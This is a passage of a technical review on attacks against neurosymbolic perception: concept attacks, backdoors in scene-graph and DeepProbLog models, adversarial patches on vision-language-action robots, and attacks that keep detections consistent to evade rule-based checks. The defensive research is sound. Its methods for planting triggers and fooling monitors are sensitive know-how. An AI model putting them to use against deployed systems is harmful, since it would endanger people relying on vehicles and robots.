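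The defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images. At each step, the algorithm searches for a small perturbation that makes the concept errors as large as possible, then adjusts the model to give the right concepts for the perturbed image too. With hybrid training, this cut erasure from 59% to 23% on birds and from 54% to 1% on X-rays. Introduction attacks on birds were harder to stop. Attackers could add false concepts equal to 31% of the original list without the defence and 23% with it. These results cover only particular attacks and do not prove that a better attack would fail.

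Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, put such attacks into a more general form. The attacker chooses a rule that connects concepts with a class, for instance

`¬octagonal → ¬stop_sign`

and looks for a small perturbation that makes the network break it. A successful attack can produce an image that the network still classifies as a stop sign although it no longer detects an octagon. The networks in the study were ordinary classifiers without a concept layer. Dankworth and colleagues added concept outputs afterwards by fitting simple linear classifiers to the networks' internal activations. In this framework, an ordinary attack on the class is the special case of a rule with no condition.

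They also retrained networks on the rule-breaking images, hoping to teach them to rely on the right features. To test this, they gave traffic-sign classifiers a shortcut by pasting a small coloured rectangle into the pictures, with a different rectangle for each class. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the new method improved accuracy (F1 score) by 0.5 to 2 points in three of five networks and made no difference in the other two. It was usually weaker against ordinary attacks. Under attack, one network scored 0.69 after the new training, 0.87 after ordinary adversarial training and 0 without any retraining.

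Dankworth and colleagues warn against using the share of satisfied rules to measure how well a network reasons. A network that never detects an octagon cannot break the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign". A monitor that checked a car's perception against that rule would not flag this network, however many stop signs the network missed.

### Does a bottleneck protect the answer?

*Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, by Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), reached a more favourable conclusion about concept bottlenecks. The researchers trained one architecture in three ways: sequentially, jointly, and as an ordinary network that learned only the classes. They then attacked the class predictions and measured how often the models still got the class right.

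On digits, the sequential model beat the ordinary network by 3.67 percentage points and the joint model by 2.15 once the perturbations were large enough. On birds, the ordinary network was more accurate on clean images and under the weakest attacks, but the sequential model led by 10.7 points when attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.005.

Adversarial training reversed this result. After all three models had trained on attacked bird images, the ordinary network was about 9 points ahead of the bottleneck models. It also did better against two kinds of attack that none of the models had been trained on. On this evidence, a designer who plans to use adversarial training has little reason to expect extra protection from the bottleneck.

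In their theoretical explanation, Rasheed and colleagues write the model as h(g(x)), where g finds the concepts and h predicts the class. They argue that g filters out irrelevant variation in the image, so small changes to x have less influence on the output. But the ordinary network in their experiment has the same two parts and differs only in its training, so the formula gives no reason for one to be less sensitive than the other. The filtering is an assumption that has to be tested by experiment.

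The two studies do not directly conflict, because Sinha and colleagues held the class fixed and attacked the concepts, whereas Rasheed and colleagues attacked the class and did not measure the concepts. A model can therefore withstand attacks on the class but not attacks on the concepts. Concept attacks are usually the more relevant test for a neurosymbolic controller, because its rules may use a single concept that a bird classifier could get wrong and still identify the bird.

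Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile*, tried to explain the mixed findings with a single experimental setup. They used an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers, called the latent vector, into a picture, and inserted a layer in the middle with one switch for each concept. They could then alter a picture gradually by adding noise to the latent vector, or change named features, such as the colour of a wing, by flipping switches.

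Zhang and colleagues gave the same pictures to a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, and a concept bottleneck model built on the same pretrained network. They kept only pictures that both models initially classified the same way, then counted how often each model's classification changed. The table gives some of the results for birds, with 15 concepts.

| Change to the picture | Standard classifier changed its answer | Bottleneck model changed its answer |
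|---|---|---|
| Smallest latent change | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Largest latent change | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept flipped | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts flipped | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts flipped | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The bottleneck model was less stable in all nine tests on birds, and each difference was statistically significant at the 5% level when considered alone. But running nine tests makes a false positive more likely. After the researchers applied the Holm correction to account for this, only the difference for five flipped concepts, about 2 percentage points, remained significant (p = 0.032). The five samples behind each test could also overlap, and they all used the same trained models, so the p-values don't indicate whether a newly trained pair of models would differ in the same direction.

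RIVAL-10, a dataset of ten everyday categories with 18 attributes, was too easy to show a difference between the bottleneck model and the standard classifier. Latent changes almost never altered an answer, and flipping ten concepts did so in about 6% of cases for both models. Zhang and colleagues made the task harder by adding ten categories that resembled the original ones. With ResNet-50, the bottleneck model was then more stable under latent changes. For example, it changed 6.1% of its answers, against 8.0% for the standard classifier. When they replaced ResNet-50 with DenseNet-161, another standard network, the bottleneck model was less stable, changing 10.0% of its answers against 6.7%. Adding more concepts also had no consistent effect.

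Those tests used random changes. Zhang and colleagues instead searched for the most harmful changes, using bird images. The bottleneck model resisted latent attacks better than the standard classifier did, but it was more vulnerable to concept attacks. The researchers conclude that a bottleneck filters out some kinds of variation but adds a new point of attack, and that earlier studies disagreed because they measured different things.

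This is a reasonable account, but the experiments do not recreate the results they are meant to reconcile. Sinha, Rasheed and their colleagues changed individual pixels, which Zhang and colleagues did not do, and they trained their bottlenecks differently. Flipping a concept in the generator also changes what the picture shows. If a bird gets new wings, a new beak and a new breast colour, the correct answer may be a different species. By contrast, when an attacker hides a pedestrian from a car, the pedestrian is still there. The percentages in the table therefore measure how sensitive the models are, not how often someone fooled them.

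### Certificates for flipped concepts

Zhang and colleagues also used randomised smoothing to find how many flipped concepts a classifier could provably withstand. The method takes a vote over many randomly altered copies of an input. If the majority is large enough, the method proves, with a stated level of confidence, that the vote would stay the same even if an attacker flipped up to Δ concepts.

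On birds, the average Δ was between 0.001 and 0.009, depending on the model and the amount of random flipping, so for almost every picture the method could not guarantee the answer against even one flipped concept. This was true even at the lowest noise level, where the vote matched the original answer for every picture. Agreement under random flips therefore does not prove that an answer would survive a deliberately chosen one.

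On RIVAL-10, the average number of certified flips was about 1.0, 1.8 and 3.0 at the three noise levels, with little difference between the two models. The 1.0 is the highest possible value, because with 1,000 altered copies and so little noise, even a unanimous vote can certify only one flip.

These certificates apply to the voting version of the classifier and to the switches inside the generator. A controller's designer would want a limit on how many concepts a detector would report wrongly if someone altered the pixels of a real photograph, and the certificates don't provide one.

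### An attack on the concept vector

Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, skipped the image and asked how far the concept scores must move before the predicted class changes. The model in the study recognises 15 species of bird from 312 concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1. Its second stage is linear, so class i gets the score w_i · c + b_i, where c is the list of concept scores and w_i a list of weights. The smallest change to c that brings class t level with the current class y has length

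‖δ‖ = (score of y − score of t) / ‖w_t − w_y‖

which is the ordinary distance from a point to a plane. For the standard model, Sridhar reports a typical value of 0.46. Switching one concept from 0 to 1 is a change of length 1, so less than half of that, spread over many concepts, was enough to change the species.

The abstract describes these perturbations as "operating on input pixels", but the calculation starts from the concept scores and never uses an image. Sridhar connects the two with a standard inequality. If the detector's output can change by at most L times as much as its input, a concept change of length d requires an image change of at least d/L. The inequality is correct, but the study gives no value for L, which can be so large in deep networks that the inequality guarantees almost nothing. The direct evidence about pixels is two example pictures on which the standard model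 changed its answer and the defended model did not.

The defence, SPECTRA, adds a term to the training objective that rewards the model for a larger computed distance. According to the abstract, it raised the smallest successful change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and kept accuracy within 2.2% of the original. The results contain both figures, but for different models.

| Strength of the defence | Accuracy | Reported smallest change |
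|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.079 | 70.7% | 1.97 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.092 | 60.2% | 236 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 0.300 | 54.9% | 49 million |

The model with a reported distance of 14.30 lost only 2 points of accuracy, while the one with a distance of 4,250 lost more than 10.

Despite its name, the larger figure also can't be the average size of the smallest successful change, because that average can't exceed √312, or about 17.7. This is the greatest possible distance between two lists of 312 numbers between 0 and 1, reached when they differ by 1 in every place. A model that gets 61.6% of 15 species right must give different answers to different birds, so for any bird, some other valid list of concept scores, at most 17.7 away, leads to a different answer.

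Even the figure of 14.30 is doubtful, because completely reversing about 204 of the 312 concepts would produce a change of that length. Many of the 312 are alternatives, such as the possible colours of the same wing, so any one bird should have only a minority of them, and two species are unlikely to differ in 204.

The way the distance is calculated may explain the inflated numbers. When there are more than two classes, Sridhar's algorithm by default solves a set of equations that makes all the losing classes tie just behind the new winner. An attacker only needs to put the new class ahead, however the others rank. If two losing classes have nearly identical weights, forcing them to tie can take an enormous change that an attacker wouldn't need to make. Training that rewards a large computed distance could push the model towards such weights.

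The reported distances are not evidence that SPECTRA is secure, though it may still be useful. The study omits the obvious test of attacking the pixels of many images and comparing how often the standard and defended models change their answers.

### Planting a false relation

The attacks so far change single features, such as a colour or shape. Rules often need relations as well, such as whether one object is in front of another. Scene graph generation networks supply these relations by describing a picture as a list of triples, for example "person, in front of, car". Each triple is in effect a predicate with two arguments.

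Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway*, planted a backdoor in such networks. Their attacker controls the training and then passes the finished model on to others, and so has more power than the malicious data supplier in Corallo and colleagues' study. When a picture contains a small patch, the network labels the objects related to a car as "in front of" it, whatever the true relation. The patch doesn't have to be on or near the car.

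The backdoor is designed to leave the objects and their positions correct. Comparing the list of objects with a second sensor's data would therefore reveal no error, but a rule such as "don't pull out if something is in front of the car" would be applied to a false premise.

Chang and colleagues trained three models with fewer than 1% of the training pictures altered. They counted an attack as successful if the false relation appeared among the network's 100 highest-ranked triples, and subtracted the rate at which it appeared without the patch. The net success rates were 59.0%, 43.3% and 43.8%. Among the top 20 triples, they were 27.1%, 18.3% and 41.2%. A controller that used only the most confident relations would therefore have been less exposed with two of the three models. On clean pictures, the share of true relations the models found fell by between 0.3 and 2.3 percentage points, too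 little to arouse much suspicion. A less plausible false relation, "lying on", worked about as well in the two models the researchers tried it on.

Chang and colleagues also traced how a patch in one part of the picture can affect a relation between objects in another. These networks combine information about the two objects with a summary of the whole picture. When the researchers replaced that summary with one computed from the same picture without the patch, net success dropped to 0%, 0% and 1.0%, which shows that the attack works mainly through the summary. Replacing the summary isn't a usable defence, because a real system has no clean copy of the picture. Keeping the patch's influence out of the summary during training also made two of the models noticeably worse at finding true relations.

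All these results concern the scene graph itself. Chang and colleagues mention driving as a possible application but do not connect the graph to a planner or controller.

### Vision-language models as detectors

In ViPlan and on the Spot robot, the detector is a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions about the scene. An attack would have to change the answer to a particular question, such as whether the robot is holding a bowl, without changing the scene. The attack's success rate would be the share of questions on which it flipped a correct answer.

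Studies of attacks on vision-language-action models instead measure how often the robot fails its task. These models are closely related to vision-language models, but they turn a camera image and an instruction directly into a movement. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) designed a patch using only the first part of a task and placed it in the robot's view. In simulation, patches designed from the first 40 frames made 72% to 90% of episodes fail, depending on the set of tasks. Three earlier patch methods, given the same frames, made 46% to 62% fail. Wang and colleagues also tested their patch on physical robots.

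Part of Wang and colleagues' method resembles an attack on grounding, because the patch is meant to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction, such as a bowl. But the model doesn't output whether it has found the bowl, and no rule uses such an output. The patch is also meant to make the robot's movements irregular, so a failed episode could come from either effect or both. Wang and colleagues themselves treat the shift in attention only as a proxy for a change in grounding.

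The failure rates therefore can't be carried over to a planner that asks questions. A patch that ruins a smooth arm movement might not change the answer about the bowl. If a patch does change that answer, it might not affect any movement until the planner next checks that predicate. ViPlan asks a new round of questions after an unexpected answer, which gives the planner a chance to correct the error, but a patch that is still in view could affect the new answers too.

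## Does the logic stop false symbols from reaching the action?

A false symbol does harm only if the symbolic program derives a harmful output from it. Some designers therefore hope the rules will act as a filter, since an attacker who wants a certain output has to find concepts that produce it under rules the attacker can't change. Corallo and colleagues tested this by planting backdoors in DeepProbLog models and in ordinary neural networks, then comparing how often the triggers worked. Their experiments run from a tampered image through the concepts to the program's output, but no vehicle acts on that output.

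### A matched comparison

For every task, the researchers trained two models with the same image-processing network (the encoder), data and training procedure. They differ only in the last step. DeepProbLog converts the encoder's output into concepts and derives the answer from its rules, while the ordinary network uses a learned layer to compute the answer directly from that output. Any large difference in the attack's success should therefore come from the last step.

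In two of the four tasks, the model adds or multiplies a handwritten digit and a whole number from 0 to 9 that it receives as context. In the third, the model names an item of clothing in a picture, and the context is a second item. The program allows an answer only if the two items suit the same season and belong on different parts of the body. The fourth is the driving task with 21 concepts and four actions.

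The triggers in the four backdoor methods are a visible patch (BadNet), a slight warping of the picture (WaNet), a change to some of its frequency components (FTrojan), and a blended-in reflection (ReFool). Corallo and colleagues altered 10% of the training examples and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. In the targeted version, the attacker chooses one false answer for all the poisoned examples, and the attack succeeds only if the trigger produces that answer. In the untargeted version, any wrong answer counts as a success.

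Ordinary testing would have been unlikely to expose these backdoors. On driving images without a trigger, DeepProbLog's accuracy was 84.8% after training on unpoisoned data and between 82.9% and 83.4% after targeted BadNet poisoning.

### How far one false concept can go

Corallo and colleagues define the reachability of a target answer y_t as

R(y_t) = max_z Σ_c π(c) · 1[K(z, c) = y_t]

where π(c) is the share of test inputs that have context c. In words: take one concept and add up the shares of all the contexts in which it leads to the target. Do the same for every other concept, and keep the largest total.

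In the multiplication task, suppose each number from 0 to 9 is equally common as a context. If the target is 0, a detector that always reports the digit 0 will produce it in every context, so the reachability is 1. If the target is 13, no two digits have that product, so the reachability is 0. If the target is 24, four pairs of digits have that product (3 × 8, 4 × 6, 6 × 4 and 8 × 3), but each digit works in only one context. A detector that always reports 8 produces 24 only when the context is 3, so the reachability is 0.1.

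The table compares reachability in the actual test data with BadNet's success rate, where 1 would mean that the trigger always worked.

| Task and target | Reachability | Ordinary network | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition: 0 | 0.100 | 0.999 | 0.079 |
| Addition: 9 | 0.105 | 0.998 | 0.098 |
| Addition: 13 | 0.105 | 0.999 | 0.101 |
| Multiplication: 0 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Multiplication: 13 | 0.000 | 0.599 | 0.000 |
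| Multiplication: 24 | 0.102 | 0.807 | 0.100 |
| Clothing: bag | 0.812 | 0.999 | 0.816 |
| Clothing: ankle boot | 0.566 | 0.999 | 0.567 |
| Clothing: T-shirt | 0.605 | 0.994 | 0.588 |

DeepProbLog's results follow reachability closely, so a designer could have predicted them from the rules and contexts before training. Reachability does not limit the ordinary network. Corallo and colleagues write that every attack on it had a success rate of at least 0.84 for the product 13, but their results list 0.599 for BadNet. The spread of that figure suggests that the backdoor worked in three of the five runs.

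The backdoor fooled DeepProbLog's detector much more often than it produced the target result. With 24 as the target, the trigger succeeded on 13.7% of inputs with context 3, 33.1% with context 4, 36.7% with context 6 and 14.4% with context 8. These contexts require the false digits 8, 6, 4 and 3, respectively. If the pictures are similar across contexts, the four rates add up to the share of triggered pictures that the detector classified as one of those digits, which is about 98%. The overall success rate was only about 10% because the false digit usually appeared with a context that did not lead to 24.

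The program also gave wrong answers on those other inputs. The rules kept the attacker from choosing which wrong answer it gave, but did little to prevent errors. For example, if the detector reports a false 8 and the context is 5, the program outputs 40. In the addition task, every false digit produces a false sum, whatever the context.

Visualizations of the encoder's internal representations support the same conclusion. Triggered images formed a separate cluster in the DeepProbLog model when only 1% of the training data was poisoned, a lower rate than in the ordinary network.

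An average over contexts can also understate the danger in a particular one. The T-shirt trigger worked on at least 99.7% of inputs when the second item was trousers, sandals, sneakers or a bag, and on none when it was anything else. If an attacker can wait for a suitable context, the rules would block almost no attempts. For example, if a car's context is a map entry for the next junction, the attacker might choose a junction where the trigger works.

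Corallo and colleagues derive reachability as an upper limit on the success rate by assuming that the trigger makes the detector report the same concept in every picture. They later call the limit "attack-agnostic", which is true for some targets but not for all. The limit holds without the assumption when the attacker would gain nothing by varying the false concept. For example, no digit leads to the product 13 in any context, the digit 0 leads to the product 0 in every context, and the program in the clothing task can answer "bag" only if the detector reports a bag. For the sum 9, however, each context from 0 to 9 requires a different digit, so the rules would permit a success rate of 1, not 0.1, if the false digit could vary with the context. A single fixed trigger can hardly achieve this in the arithmetic tasks, because the picture doesn't contain the context.

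The published success rates also seem to include inputs that needed no attack. The study's definition excludes inputs whose correct answer is already the target, so a trigger with no effect should score 0. FTrojan failed on both arithmetic tasks, yet its score for the product 0 is 0.190 with either model, and 19 of the 100 possible pairs of digit and context have the product 0. The other targets match in the same way. For example, six pairs add up to 13, and the scores for that target are 0.058 and 0.059. Counting these inputs hardly affects the rates near 0.999 and cannot affect those of 0.000, but it makes DeepProbLog's rates of about 0.1 hard to interpret, because a model with no backdoor would score 0.1 for the sum 9.

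### The driving task

The driving task has no separate context, so reachability is 1 if any assignment of the concepts leads to the target actions and 0 otherwise. Each cell of the table gives the success rate against the ordinary network, followed by the rate against DeepProbLog.

| Target | BadNet | WaNet | FTrojan | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.979 / 0.973 | 0.512 / 0.585 | 0.858 / 0.913 | 0.913 / 0.913 |
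| Stop | 0.979 / 0.984 | 0.523 / 0.475 | 0.909 / 0.913 | 0.936 / 0.931 |
| No action | 0.996 / 0.993 | 0.532 / 0.465 | 0.916 / 0.928 | 0.943 / 0.943 |
| Forward and stop | 0.997 / 0.000 | 0.422 / 0.000 | 0.934 / 0.000 | 0.939 / 0.000 |

DeepProbLog blocked "forward and stop" completely, because the program derives "forward" only if there is no reason to stop and "stop" only if there is one. For the other three targets, the rules made no consistent difference.

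The logic blocks "forward and stop", the target an attacker has least use for. An attacker who wants to cause a crash needs the car to go forward, and BadNet achieved that with a success rate of 0.973. A one-line check on the ordinary network's output could also have caught "forward and stop".

"No action" never occurs in the clean training data, so the models could learn it only from the poisoned examples. DeepProbLog still produced it at a rate of 0.993. Its logic program blocks outputs that contradict the rules, but an output can satisfy the rules even if no clean example contains it.

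The rules also deal with contradictions among the detected concepts, but not in the way a cautious driver would. As printed in the study's appendix, they treat a scene with both a reason to go and a reason to stop as invalid, and derive neither "forward" nor "stop" from it. Suppose a red light gives "reason to stop" a probability of 0.95, and an attacker adds a false "reason to go" with a probability of 0.97. If the two are independent and there is no obstacle, the possible assignments are:

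- both reasons, 0.97 × 0.95 = 0.9215, from which the program derives neither action
- only a reason to go, 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0485, which leads to "forward"
- only a reason to stop, 0.03 × 0.95 = 0.0285, which leads to "stop"
- neither reason, 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.0015, which leads to neither action

The program discards the most probable assignment as contradictory, and "forward" then ranks above "stop". A designer who wants contradictory detections to stop the car has to write that into the rules.

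### When any error will do

Untargeted attacks show more directly that the rules do little to protect the answer. The table again lists the success rate against the ordinary network first and DeepProbLog second.

| Task | BadNet | WaNet | FTrojan | ReFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.984 / 0.926 | 0.556 / 0.864 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.820 / 0.832 |
| Multiplication | 0.798 / 0.516 | 0.833 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.912 / 0.127 |
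| Clothing | 0.997 / 0.783 | 0.983 / 0.738 | 0.302 / 0.199 | 0.976 / 0.763 |
| Driving | 0.946 / 0.957 | 0.441 / 0.429 | 0.851 / 0.849 | 0.832 / 0.815 |

DeepProbLog did somewhat better than the ordinary network on clothing and much better on multiplication, but no better overall on addition or driving. In these experiments, each poisoned example was labeled with the next answer in the list, such as 14 instead of 13. For addition, the detector can match these labels by reporting each triggered digit as one higher than it is, and the pattern of errors shows that it learned to do this. One trigger can therefore produce different concepts in different pictures, which the reachability limit assumes cannot happen.

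Corallo and colleagues attribute the better result for multiplication to the large number of possible answers. But most of the poisoned labels also contradicted the rules, so the detector could not learn a digit that would produce them. If the digit is 4 and the context is 6, for example, the right answer is 24 and the false label is 25, but no digit multiplied by 6 makes 25. The protection may owe as much to this choice of false labels as to multiplication itself.

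The study covers only tasks with a single image, and its attacker can falsify final answers but not concept labels. Corallo and colleagues warn that an attacker with access to both could teach the detector false concepts that agree with the rules. As a defence, they suggest giving the program more trusted context so that fewer false outputs remain reachable.

Unlike DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks use rules to shape training but not to compute the answer. An earlier bachelor's thesis, *Towards Benchmarking the Robustness of Neuro-Symbolic Learning against Data Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* (Guranda, 2025), applied BadNet to these networks. On the task of adding two pictured digits, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the trigger and on whether it appeared in one picture or both.

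The 0% results can understate the attack's effect, because Guranda counted an attack as successful only if the model classified each triggered digit as a 1. With triggers in both pictures, one model never met this criterion but still gave the attacker's intended sum, 2, in 45% of cases. It had learned a false sum without the intended digits, much like a reasoning shortcut. Guranda ran each configuration with only one random seed, so the exact figures could change with another.

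### How a rule can spread an error

In the experiments so far, a false concept affected only the answer. Teso (2020) showed with a small calculation, in *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?*, that rules connecting several concepts can also carry an error from one concept to another.

A system has to recognise two handwritten digits from 1 to 4, given the rule that they add up to 5. The pictures show a 1 and a 4. For the first picture, the detector gives 1 a probability of 0.9 and 2 a probability of 0.1. The second picture is so unclear that all four digits get about 0.25, with 4 very slightly ahead. Without the rule, the system picks the most probable digit for each picture and gets both right. Adding the rule doesn't change the answer, but it raises the system's confidence in the pair from about 0.23 to 0.9.

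Now an attacker alters the first picture so that its two probabilities swap, giving 0.1 for a 1 and 0.9 for a 2. Without the rule, the system answers (2, 4), which has one mistake. That pair adds up to 6, so the rule excludes it. The remaining candidates have these weights:

(1, 4): 0.1 × 0.25 ≈ 0.025

(2, 3): 0.9 × 0.25 ≈ 0.225

The attacker changed only one picture, but the system now gets both digits wrong. It answers (2, 3), which satisfies the rule, with a confidence of about 0.9.

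This result depends on the second picture being unclear. If the detector gave the 4 a probability of 0.97 and each alternative 0.01, the weights would be 0.097 for (1, 4) and 0.009 for (2, 3), and the same rule would correct the attacked digit. When the probability of the 4 is above 0.75, the evidence from the second picture outweighs the attack on the first. A rule that connects two predicates can therefore repair an error or spread it, depending on which detector is more confident.

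Teso concludes that making one network robust is not enough, because an error in any network can affect the others. He also notes that knowing the rules might help an attacker cause a chosen error with a smaller change. The example is purely arithmetical and involves no trained network, real attack or attempt to get around a defence.

### Rules as a check on perception

A system can also use rules to check the detector's output instead of computing the answer with them. If the detected facts contradict one another, the system can reject the input or raise an alarm. This is promising because attacks that ignore the rules often break them. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) found that up to 82% of the inputs altered by a standard attack violated rules learned from network-intrusion and phishing data. In one domain, correcting the inputs to fit the rules restored 34% of the model's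 accuracy.

*Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) proposes comparing scene graphs from two sensors. A vision-language model produces one graph from the camera image. Hand-written geometric rules produce the other from the positions of objects detected by LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser light. The system then looks for relations that differ between the graphs.

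The defence targets an attack that moves an object in the LiDAR data directly towards or away from the car. From the camera's viewpoint, the object stays in nearly the same place, so an ordinary comparison of the two sensors' detections finds no conflict. In one analysis, an object could move by more than 40 metres while its outline still overlapped the camera's outline of it by over 90%. In the threat model, the attacker can alter the detected positions directly, and LiDAR spoofing is one possible way to cause such a change.

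In the simulated scene that Hallyburton and Pajic describe in detail, the attacker moved a van further away. The two graphs matched before the attack, but afterwards they differed on the van's position relative to a truck. This shows that the comparison can work, but the study gives no detection or false-alarm rates. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that incomplete or uncertain graphs can lead to wrong conclusions.

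The attack in this study was designed to fool the comparison of outlines, and the attacker didn't adapt it to the comparison of graphs. A graph with relations such as "in front of" and "near" leaves out exact distances, so a van could move some way without changing any relation. Hallyburton and Pajic say that the check helps if attackers cannot consistently compromise all the sensors at once. The check might catch the false "in front of" relation that Chang and colleagues planted with a backdoor, since the LiDAR graph computes that relation independently, but neither study tested this.

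*NeuroShield* (Sarvestani, Schmidt and Roohi, 2026) trains a traffic-sign classifier using rules, such as one requiring a stop sign to be red and octagonal. The network also predicts each sign's shape, colour and icon, and training penalises it for being confident about a class that those predictions don't support. The table shows the percentage of signs it classified correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The one-step attack, FGSM, is quick, and the multi-step attack, PGD, is stronger.

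| Training | No attack | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7 | 36.7 | 25.5 |
| Rules only | 97.9 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| One-step adversarial training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| One-step adversarial training with rules | 98.2 | 63.1 | 42.7 |
| Multi-step adversarial training | 4.5 | 43.6 | 38.7 |
| Multi-step adversarial training with rules | 98.5 | 65.8 | 56.0 |

Rules alone made the network weaker against the multi-step attack. Sarvestani and colleagues report that combining rules with adversarial training gained 17.35 points against that attack, but the baseline for this comparison probably had a fault in training or testing. It classified only 4.5% of unaltered signs correctly, compared with 43.6% of signs under the one-step attack. The one-step baseline is more believable, and adding rules to it gained 7.7 points against the multi-step attack.

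Sarvestani and colleagues used only these two standard attacks, which try to change the class without taking the rules into account. They did not test an attack that tries to change the class and its attributes together, for example by making the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign and also detect a round shape and the matching icon.

### Attackers who know the rules

Some studies of image classifiers have tested attackers who adapt. Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, turned logical rules into numerical penalties and rejected any image whose total penalty was too high. For the rule "every cat is an animal", the penalty is

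score(cat) × (1 − score(animal))

Suppose the rule is that every cat is an animal. If an attacker makes a motorbike score 0.9 as a cat but only 0.1 as an animal, the penalty for breaking the rule is 0.81. If the attacker also raises the animal score to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. To satisfy a second rule, that no vehicle is an animal, the attacker must also lower the vehicle score.

Melacci and colleagues found that the rules were especially good at detecting attacks by people who didn't know them. An attacker who knew the rules could still avoid detection, but needed a larger perturbation. It is an open question how easily an attacker could work out secret rules, but a maker who publishes a controller's rules for transparency loses the protection that secrecy provides.

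*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) found that a check on the relations between labels caught ordinary attacks but missed attacks that kept the labels consistent. *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) adapted an attack to evade a check that used neural networks, rather than logical rules, to judge whether objects belonged together. In most cases, the attack fooled the object detector more than 85% of the time and got past the check more than 80% of the time.

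Logic can reject a contradictory set of facts, but a false fact that fits the others can pass. For the car with one rule, the most dangerous false report is "green light, no obstacle", which a working detector also reports at every clear junction. A consistency rule that rejected this combination would stop the car from ever driving on. To detect the error, the program needs a conflicting fact, such as an obstacle report from a second sensor that the attacker hasn't compromised.

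## What if a symbol never meant what its name says?

Every attack described so far tampers with an input or the training data. But a detector can also learn the wrong meaning for a symbol during ordinary training. This can happen when the training data have labels only for final answers, because more than one set of symbol meanings may lead to those answers.

Suppose engineers train a car on dashcam images labelled only "stop" or "go", and give it this rule:

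`stop ← red_light ∨ pedestrian`

The car stops if the detector reports a red light or a pedestrian, and goes otherwise. The engineers intend the detector to label each correctly, but a detector that swaps the two labels makes the car stop in exactly the same images. Both detectors therefore fit the training data equally well.

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) used a similar example and then imagined moving the detector to an ambulance, which in an emergency may pass red lights and has to stop only for pedestrians. The table shows what happens with the swapped detector under both sets of rules.

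| On the road | Detector reports | Action under the car's rule | Right action in an emergency | Ambulance's action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | nothing | go | go | go |
| Red light | pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
| Pedestrian | red light | stop | stop | go |
| Both | both | stop | stop | stop |

The ambulance waits at an empty junction and drives at a pedestrian, although its rules are correct and nobody has altered an image.

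### When the answers leave the meanings open

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction to the subject, define a reasoning shortcut by comparing the true concepts with the reported ones. Write g for the true values of all the concepts in a scene, α(g) for the values the detector reports, and β for the rules that turn concepts into an answer. The detector has learned a shortcut if

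β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data

but α(g) differs from g for at least one possible g. In plain words, the rules give the right answer for every combination of facts seen in training, even though the detector gets some of the facts wrong.

If each image determines its concepts and the concepts determine the answer, we can count the shortcuts. The car's two concepts have four combinations. Only "no red light, no pedestrian" leads to "go", so the detector must report that one correctly. The other three lead to "stop", and the detector can report each of them as any of the three. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every answer right. One is the correct reading, and the other 26 are shortcuts. If the car also needs a green light before it goes, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop", and the number of shortcuts rises to 7⁷ − 1, or 823,542.

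More images of the same kind would not help, because the count already assumes that every combination appears in training. Missing combinations make the problem worse. Suppose a digit adder trains on only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A detector that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 still gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes the ambiguity. The first new sum fixes the meaning of 5, which fixes 3 and 4, and then 2.

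If the shortcut count is zero, then in DeepProbLog and similar systems, any model that fits the answers perfectly, given unlimited data, is guaranteed to have the right concepts. A high count means training could end in a shortcut, but does not mean it will.

Designers can check a task for shortcuts before training. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built a tool that counts the possible solutions, including the intended one. A rule that requires three facts to all be true has 6 solutions, because the facts can be swapped. A rule that asks whether an odd number of the three are true has 24, or 192 if the training data contain only one example. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries of this kind in the rules.

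### Right answers from wrong concepts

A swapped detector scores the same as a correct one on any test that resembles the training data, so researchers cannot detect the fault from task accuracy. Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark, rsbench, therefore scores the concepts separately and lets them change the rules after training. It uses the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections into a number from 0 to 1 (perfect).

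In one digit task with a restricted set of training pairs, DeepProbLog scored 0.94 on the sums and 0.06 on the digits. The table gives results for computer-generated driving scenes, averaged over ten training runs. The last column gives results under rules like the ambulance's.

| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions after the rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
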